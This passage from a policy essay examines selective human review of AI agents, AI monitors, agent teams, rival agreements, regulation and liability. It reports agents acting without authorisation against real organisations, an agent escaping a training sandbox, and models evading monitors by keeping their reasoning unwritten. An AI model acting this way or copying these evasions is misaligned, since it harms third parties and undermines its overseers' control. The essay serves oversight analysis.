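The checks cost 20. Checkers still catch 80% of errors, so the risky tasks cause 360 of harm instead of 1,800, and the other 90 tasks cause 200. If the firm bears all the harm, it earns 1,000 − 20 − 560, or 420 a day. If it bears a fifth of it, it earns 1,000 − 20 − 112, or 868 a day.

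| What the firm does | Tasks a day | Profit if it bears all the harm | Profit if it bears a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 100 | −1,000 | 600 |
| Checks everything, at human review speed | 20 | 80 | 144 |
| Checks everything, with enough staff | 100 | 400 | 720 |
| Checks the ten risky tasks | 100 | 420 | 868 |
| Forbids the ten risky tasks and checks nothing | 90 | 700 | 860 |

In the original example, a firm that bore only a fifth of the harm made the most money by dropping all its checks. Here it makes more by keeping a few, so a rival that drops them all earns less.

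Selective review does slightly better than checking everything with unlimited staff. A check on a risky task prevents 144 units of harm on average, while a check on any other task prevents less than the 2 units it costs.

The last row shows that review is not always the right restraint. A risky task there is worth only 10 and still does an average of 36 of harm after a check. A firm that bears all the harm should therefore forbid such tasks unless each is worth more than 38. A firm that bears only a fifth of the harm gains 8 a day by allowing them with checks, but they do 288 of harm a day to other people.

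Selective review also raises the limit on the agent's speed without removing it. If people can make 20 checks a day and one task in ten is risky, they can keep up with an agent that does 200 tasks a day. An agent that did 1,000 would leave 80 risky tasks waiting each day.

### Can a firm tell which tasks are risky?

These results assume that the firm can tell beforehand which tasks are risky. If it bears all the harm, it loses about 142 a day for each risky task it overlooks while checking a safe one instead. Overlooking two of the ten cuts its profit from 420 to about 136. Overlooking three leaves it with a small loss, which is worse than checking everything at human review speed. If the firm bears only a fifth of the harm, it loses 28 for each overlooked task and other people lose 114, so it has much less reason to sort carefully.

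Some risks are easy to recognise from the type of action, so a firm can require approval for all payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and changes to live systems. Other risks depend on how the agent carries out an ordinary task. AISI's *Incident Report* on its July test describes 122 runs of a single cybersecurity challenge with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The assignment was the same every time, so nobody could have identified the ten by reading it. Selecting runs for review by what the agents could access would have worked better, but reviewers would have had to watch every run with internet access.

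Reviewing work afterwards avoids the need to predict problems, but it can require an enormous search. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to identify the four tests in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). The same outside partner had built all four tests, so checking its work in advance might have prevented the incidents with far less effort, although this is easier to see in hindsight.

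AISI discovered its own problem through unusual data transfers and contained it within about an hour of finding it, but the agents had already acted. Inspecting actions afterwards works when a firm can still repair the damage, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup, but it doesn't work for a break-in at another organisation, which the firm can't undo.

### How well do people review?

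Even if the right ten tasks reach a reviewer, the reviewer still has to notice the errors in them. In the example, a firm that bears all the harm loses money unless its reviewers catch at least 57% of the errors in the risky tasks.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing a system makes people worse at overseeing it: "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what it is doing, so they are less prepared to step in when it matters most.

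Reviewers take shortcuts too. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is a reason to be cautious about reviewing plans instead of actions, since even a careful reader of the plan may not notice when the agent departs from it.

Poor review could also make later agents harder to review. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions to them. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training on those approvals may make later agents' reports more fluent and easier to skim, whether or not the work is good. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this could happen but do not claim to have observed it.

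Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, chatbot use and programmers' accounts of their own experience. It does not measure how quickly reviewers of agents get worse at the task or how many more errors they miss as a result. People may also adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user must follow and authorise. That makes it plausible that reviewing agents is harder to learn, but not that people can't learn it.

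Selective review should help with fatigue. Checkers who used to handle 20 tasks a day would handle ten, with twice as long for each. If those tasks are risky because the agent often gets them wrong, a checker will find an error about once in every 11 checks, which is a good reason to stay alert. If they are risky because each error does more damage, errors may still turn up only once in a hundred checks, or once every ten working days, and checkers are then much more likely to approve by habit. Selective review also does little to preserve skill, since the agent still does the work that people used to practise on.

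Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers between tasks, enforcing breaks and having people regularly do the underlying work without AI. A firm can also plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many its reviewers catch. The firm in the example could then see whether its checkers catch more than 57% of errors. But this means watching employees closely, and a manager could misuse the results in performance reviews.

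Because the firm does so few checks, it can afford to do them well. If better training and longer reviews tripled the cost of a check from 2 to 6, the firm's profit would fall only from 420 to 380.

Incentives may be harder to fix. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the work or have output targets that discourage scrutiny. The software company's instruction that its engineers double their merged pull requests was such a target.

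### How well do AI monitors review?

Using AI to sort an agent's work avoids human fatigue but has its own problems. The AI monitor can look at the agent's actions, and usually also at the reasoning the agent writes down as it plans them. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

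Recent models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written reasoning that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model AISI tested had managed problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at controlling what their written reasoning includes when told to. In simulated tests, they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

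AISI had instructed the models to try, so these tests are evidence of what models can do but don't measure how often they would do it for an ordinary customer. AISI still considers monitors useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Others expected some of this. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the properties were weakening "faster than we anticipated". OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable, though it calls its measures imperfect.

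The trend matters most to a firm that relies on a monitor to decide which actions people review. A rule that every payment needs approval works without reading the agent's reasoning, as long as the agent can't pay without triggering it. Fixed limits and lists may therefore hold up better than monitors as agents improve, although they can't detect a dangerous approach to an ordinary task.

A monitor may also flag more than people can examine. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about a letter from AISI to the British prime minister, says that about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, where an automated monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts and people looked at about 50. Those may have been the right 50 if most of the flags were trivial, but the figures don't show whether most were. The post also says that GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of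 known violations in one set-up and 51% in another when monitoring another model.

Firms also can't count on a cheap monitor. For METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one model reviewed agents' actions and tried to spot agents that were pursuing an extra task alongside their assigned one. Its accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. A firm that uses a leading model as its agent may therefore need to pay for a similarly strong monitor. Even an expensive monitor could cost less than human review of everything, though, because the agent doesn't have to wait for a person.

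### Who is responsible in a team of agents?

Firms increasingly use teams of agents and could have them check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

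Researchers gave the job of writing a program to catch sepsis cases either to one agent or to a manager agent with eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A firm can't predict how a team will behave from its model's capability or from the team's results on another task.

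Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and less likely to fix the dangers they found. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker for the news recommender.

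Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The best results came from naming one agent as safety lead, with the authority to change any part of the program, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

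This restraint adds little overhead, because one of the eight programmers takes the role and nobody has to wait for a person. It still involves a tradeoff, since a program that catches more sepsis cases also treats more patients and costs more to run. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and their goal was to make a team behave as well as a single agent. If a single agent would need a person's approval for a risky step, a team with a safety lead probably does too.

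## Can rivals agree to hold back together?

Reviewing agents' work costs money, even if only a little, so a firm that does it can still lose customers to one that doesn't. A common rule, one that binds all competitors, removes that advantage. The SEC could impose one on brokers because it regulated all of them. The French and British East India companies answered to different governments, so they had to negotiate. American and Chinese AI developers are in the same position.

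### The talks of 1753–55

The French and English in India had once made their own truce. Early in the eighteenth century, while France and England were at war, François Martin, the founder of Pondicherry, feared a Dutch attack on his weakly fortified town. He persuaded Pitt, the governor of Madras, to sign a treaty that barred the two settlements' men and ships from attacking each other. Dodwell relates that the French sent goods to Madras for safety, and that when a French squadron began seizing English ships, the council at Pondicherry tried to limit the captures. But Pondicherry was then too small to do Madras's trade much harm. By the late 1730s, the British directors wanted an annual report on "those powerful competitors, the French".

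In 1753 the French company sent Duvelaer, one of its directors, to London with his brother. According to Dodwell, they were meeting the British company's secret committee in May, a month before Shovlin says the talks began.

The French proposed that both companies stop trying to acquire territory, subjects and tax revenues, and that they stand together against pressure from Indian rulers. Shovlin says they were responding to hints from London. Alexander Hume, who oversaw the negotiations for the British company, insisted that "We desire no Conquests upon the French in India". The French were willing to drop Dupleix's claim to the south, and even to recognise Muhammad Ali as nawab if he left them alone at Gingee, an inland fortress. But they refused to give up the revenue districts around Masulipatam. In effect, they were offering to ban further conquest while keeping their own most valuable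 gains, and the British refused to accept them as a territorial power on that scale.

The French also wanted the companies' settlements and all ships east of the Cape of Good Hope, including the two kings' warships, to be neutral in any future war. The companies' merchant ships would be safe from capture even in European waters. The British company was willing to accept almost all of this, but British ministers rejected it before the end of May. The company tried again in July. In September the French offered to include the Dutch company, and the British directors nearly persuaded the Duke of Newcastle, a senior minister, but the cabinet still refused.

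Dodwell thinks the cabinet was wise to reject neutrality. France had the weaker navy, so neutrality would have protected its settlements from the British navy, the force most likely to capture them. It would also have stopped the British from interfering with further French projects in the Deccan. The later war supports this judgement, since Britain needed its fleet to take Pondicherry. But the ministers were judging the interests of the British state, which differed from those of the company as the company saw them. The company had to pay for the fighting in India, but it could not make the treaty without the ministers.

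Both governments prepared to send troops while they talked. In June the French ambassador assured Newcastle that only the usual reinforcements would sail for India, but the British knew the preparations were larger. In September the cabinet ordered the navy to get ships ready, and a squadron with troops aboard sailed the following March. Each side had good reason to protect itself in case the talks failed, but doing so gave the other more reason for distrust.

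Fighting in America effectively ended the talks before anyone in Europe ratified the provisional treaty, though nobody formally broke them off. Even a settlement that satisfied both companies might therefore have failed because of a quarrel on another continent.

### Choosing what to limit

The talks stalled over territory and sea power because each side proposed limits that would hurt the other more. An agreement also has to cover the activity that does the damage. Britain and France were officially at peace when their companies fought over Trichinopoly, but the companies got around this by fighting in support of rival Indian princes. Dodwell notes that they treated an attack at sea as a breach of the peace, perhaps because nobody would have believed there that they were only helping a prince.

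On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argues that without such an agreement, cautious companies would be left behind. It says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, "at a real competitive cost". This is some evidence that restraint puts a company at a disadvantage, although OpenAI had a reason to stress the disadvantage because it was asking rivals to hold back too.

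OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight, on a suitable average, its perplexity is eight. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called the loss.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who isn't sure that perplexity is the right measure but prefers it to computing power. Developers have made much of their recent progress by using computing power more efficiently, and a limit on the amount they use would not account for those gains.

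Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which the model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code.

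凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. If a limit covered only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, much as the East India companies fought through allies when they could not fight openly. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce models that do things people did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI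 Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that developers could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train models.

Kaplan would therefore track three more things alongside loss: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would be harder to get around but also harder to agree on, because each depends on which tests the developers choose.

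None of these measures has much to do with human review. A model that stayed within every limit could still work for thousands of firms without anyone checking its actions. An agreement on review would have to name the types of action that a person must approve, such as payments or changes to live systems. An auditor could fairly easily confirm from the records that someone had approved each action, but not that they had thought about it first.

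### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

The British could see through the ambassador's assurance in 1753 because a large squadron is hard to hide. AI developers do most of their work on computers that their rivals can't inspect.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult it is to let outsiders check. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, because an inspection that gave away a company's methods would speed up the race it was meant to slow. But without that evidence, rivals have to take METR's word, and METR says that much of what was removed could be read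 in several ways. OpenAI accepted a smaller disadvantage of the same kind when it published its perplexity figures, which gave competitors a clearer idea of its progress.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants every leading developer to have outside evaluators working inside the company with much the same access as employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and has begun the work. Permanent evaluators would be more likely than occasional visitors to notice that a company had quietly sped up again.

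An agreement also needs some response to cheating. In 1754 the only one available was to send more force, which had some effect, since the British squadron's arrival led Godeheu to return to the idea of a truce. Altman and Brockman have not said who would check that companies kept to their limits or what would happen to one that did not. If the only penalty is that everyone else starts racing again, a company that cheats keeps whatever lead it gained before the others found out. The same weakness appears in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where secrecy makes breaking away more tempting.

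Rivals sometimes copy a restraint without any agreement. According to Amodei, many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He is describing his own company's success, but the explanation is plausible because developers compete hard for researchers. It should work best for practices that researchers like and that require little sacrifice from the company. A company that stopped building new models might have trouble recruiting researchers who want to build them.

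### What the laws and pledges cover

Governments can inspect companies and punish them in ways that rivals can't, but the American government has so far relied mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could include rules on reviewing agents, but compliance would be voluntary, and the many firms that only use AI agents have not signed the accord.

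Members of Congress have put forward three stronger proposals, none of which was law by 4 December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

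These proposals will be hard to pass. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes this will produce a narrower law.

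Amodei has proposed legislation that includes a "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this limit internally. The proposed limit comes closer than the three bills to restricting how fast agents work, but it is aimed at AI research inside developers and would not cover an insurer's claims agent.

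Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is already law, requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can understand what they are doing, override them and stop them. This duty of human oversight was meant to apply from August 2026, but *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the EU has delayed it. It will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as education and justice, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

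Even then, the duty will not slow most agents to the speed of human review. Many agents are not high-risk under the Act, which treats a system that screens job applicants as high-risk but usually not one that writes accounting software. A firm with a high-risk agent must make oversight possible in proportion to the danger, and a trained supervisor with a way to stop the agent might be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities may be exempt from this requirement.

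| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Does it limit how fast agents in use may act without review? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shared limits | Proposal | No, they apply to the ability of new models |
| Amodei's speed limit | Proposal, with an internal version at Anthropic | Only for AI that helps to build new AI |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with standards due on 31 January 2027 | No, unless the new standards add a limit |
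| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | No |
| MONITOR Act | Before Congress | No, it delays the release of models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | No, but liability could encourage review |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, starting in December 2027 and August 2028 | Only for remote biometric identification |

*Regulating AI Agents* questions whether the European approach suits agents at all. The Act was written on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is on sale, but an agent may encounter new tools and situations every day. Enforcing the law also takes technical experts whom governments struggle to hire. So a firm that slows its agents to the speed of human review can't yet count on any of these measures to make its competitors do the same.

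### Objections to a common rule

Bessent's claim that China will not pause is a serious objection, because a rule that leaves out the strongest rival is not really shared. Axios quotes him as saying, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." The French faced a smaller version of this problem in 1753, when they offered to bring the Dutch into the neutrality treaty.

The objection is strongest against a limit on developing new models, because a Chinese company could use the time to catch up or move ahead, and much weaker against a rule about how firms use their agents. If American hospitals had to review their agents' riskiest decisions, no Chinese competitor would take their patients. Software companies are more exposed because they sell across borders, but a government can apply its rules to foreign firms that sell in its market. The EU's AI Act covers companies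 that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, and systems whose output people use there. Such a rule protects careful firms from less careful foreign rivals at home, but not abroad.

Bessent was also predicting what China would do. When each side believes the other won't stop, both may keep going, as the East India companies did. Amodei rejects a pause too, but wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would give the two governments some practice in sharing information they might prefer to hide, though it wouldn't restrict either side.

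Competition law is another obstacle. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, because customers then pay more for a worse choice. Companies that agreed to delay new AI models might be protecting the public or the profits on their existing models. Some companies have asked for an exemption so they can discuss the pace of development. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call this request "a ruse" and propose a different structure for the safety talks. Their suspicion is a good reason to keep any talks narrow and open to officials. It is a weaker objection to a law requiring restraint, since firms that each obey a regulator have not formed a cartel.

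Critics also worry that established companies will write rules that suit themselves. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, welcomed Amodei's first essay on slowing development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei proposed slowing down. A slowdown gives rivals less chance to overtake the leader. Rules can also cost small firms proportionally more. A $1 million audit would take a fifth of the revenue of a company that earns $5 million a year, but a negligible share of Anthropic's.

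The companies' lobbying does not entirely fit this account. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. If audits mainly protected large companies from small ones, OpenAI would have had reason to support them. Such opposition suggests that some rules would restrain OpenAI, and that its public support for shared limits may not extend to the details.

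A company can also want common limits for its own protection, without meaning to be generous or to hurt competitors. Bueno de Mesquita explains in University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that such limits relieve companies of the pressure to cut safety in order to keep up. His co-author Dziuda goes further, suggesting policies that reduce the number of competitors, combined with support for those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. This would deliberately reduce competition, which is what the critics fear. The proposal also depends on the co-authors' finding that more rivals make the race more dangerous, which Polborn's earlier model contradicts in some conditions. A government could reduce the conflict between safety rules and competition by requiring the same review of risky actions from every firm and paying for small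 firms' audits.

### Making firms pay for the harm

A liability law can make careful firms more competitive by raising the share of harm that firms bear, without prescribing how they run their agents. In the worked example, where each error did 2,000 of harm and review cut output from 100 tasks to 20, checking every task became more profitable than checking nothing once the firm bore about 44% of the harm. If review cut output only to 76, as the figures from He and colleagues' company suggested, the threshold would be about 23%.

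The share of the harm a firm bears also affects which tasks it gives its agents. If ten tasks in a hundred carry 90% of the expected harm, a firm that bears a fifth of the harm does best by checking those ten. Above about 22%, it does better to stop giving those tasks to its agents, which is also better for everyone else. So a firm may change its behaviour long before it bears all the harm, although the exact thresholds depend on the invented figures.

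Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its agents cause however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. By a well-known test from the American judge Learned Hand in 1947, a firm is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the worked example, full review at 20 tasks a day costs 840 a day, made up of 800 in lost work and 40 for the checks. If each error does 2,000 of harm, review prevents 1,920 of harm a day, so a firm that skipped it would be negligent. Skipping it would not be negligent if each error did only 500 of harm, because review would then prevent 480 a day.

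Negligence would thus require review only where it was worth the cost. To judge that, a court would need to know how often the agent goes wrong and how much review slows it. Strict liability leaves the calculation to the firm, which knows these things much better than an injured stranger does.

Lawmakers must also decide who pays when an agent causes harm. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. A developer could respond by making its agents get approval before dangerous actions, or by charging customers more if they turned that requirement off. But the customer usually decides whether anyone reviews the work, and if the developer pays for every accident, the customer has less reason to be careful. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a "many hands" problem, in which one company makes the model, another builds a product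 on it and a third uses it. If each can blame the others, the victim may have trouble collecting damages from any of them.

Liability works badly for rare disasters unless firms must also carry insurance. In the earlier example, an error happens once in 100,000 tasks and causes 2,000,000 in harm. If premiums equaled the expected harm, the fast firm would pay 2,000 a day and the careful firm 80. The fast firm would then lose 1,000 a day from the start, while the careful firm would still make 80.

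This works only if the insurer can tell the two firms apart. If it charged both the same price per task, about 17, the careful firm would lose about 187 a day even though its work was worth more than the harm it did. Because disasters are rare, insurers also have few past claims to base prices on, and each new model may behave differently from the last.

An insurer therefore has to inspect how a firm reviews its agents, much as rivals in an agreement would have to inspect each other. But a careful firm has a good reason to allow the inspection, because proof of its care lowers its premium. It also risks less by showing its records to an insurer than to a competitor.
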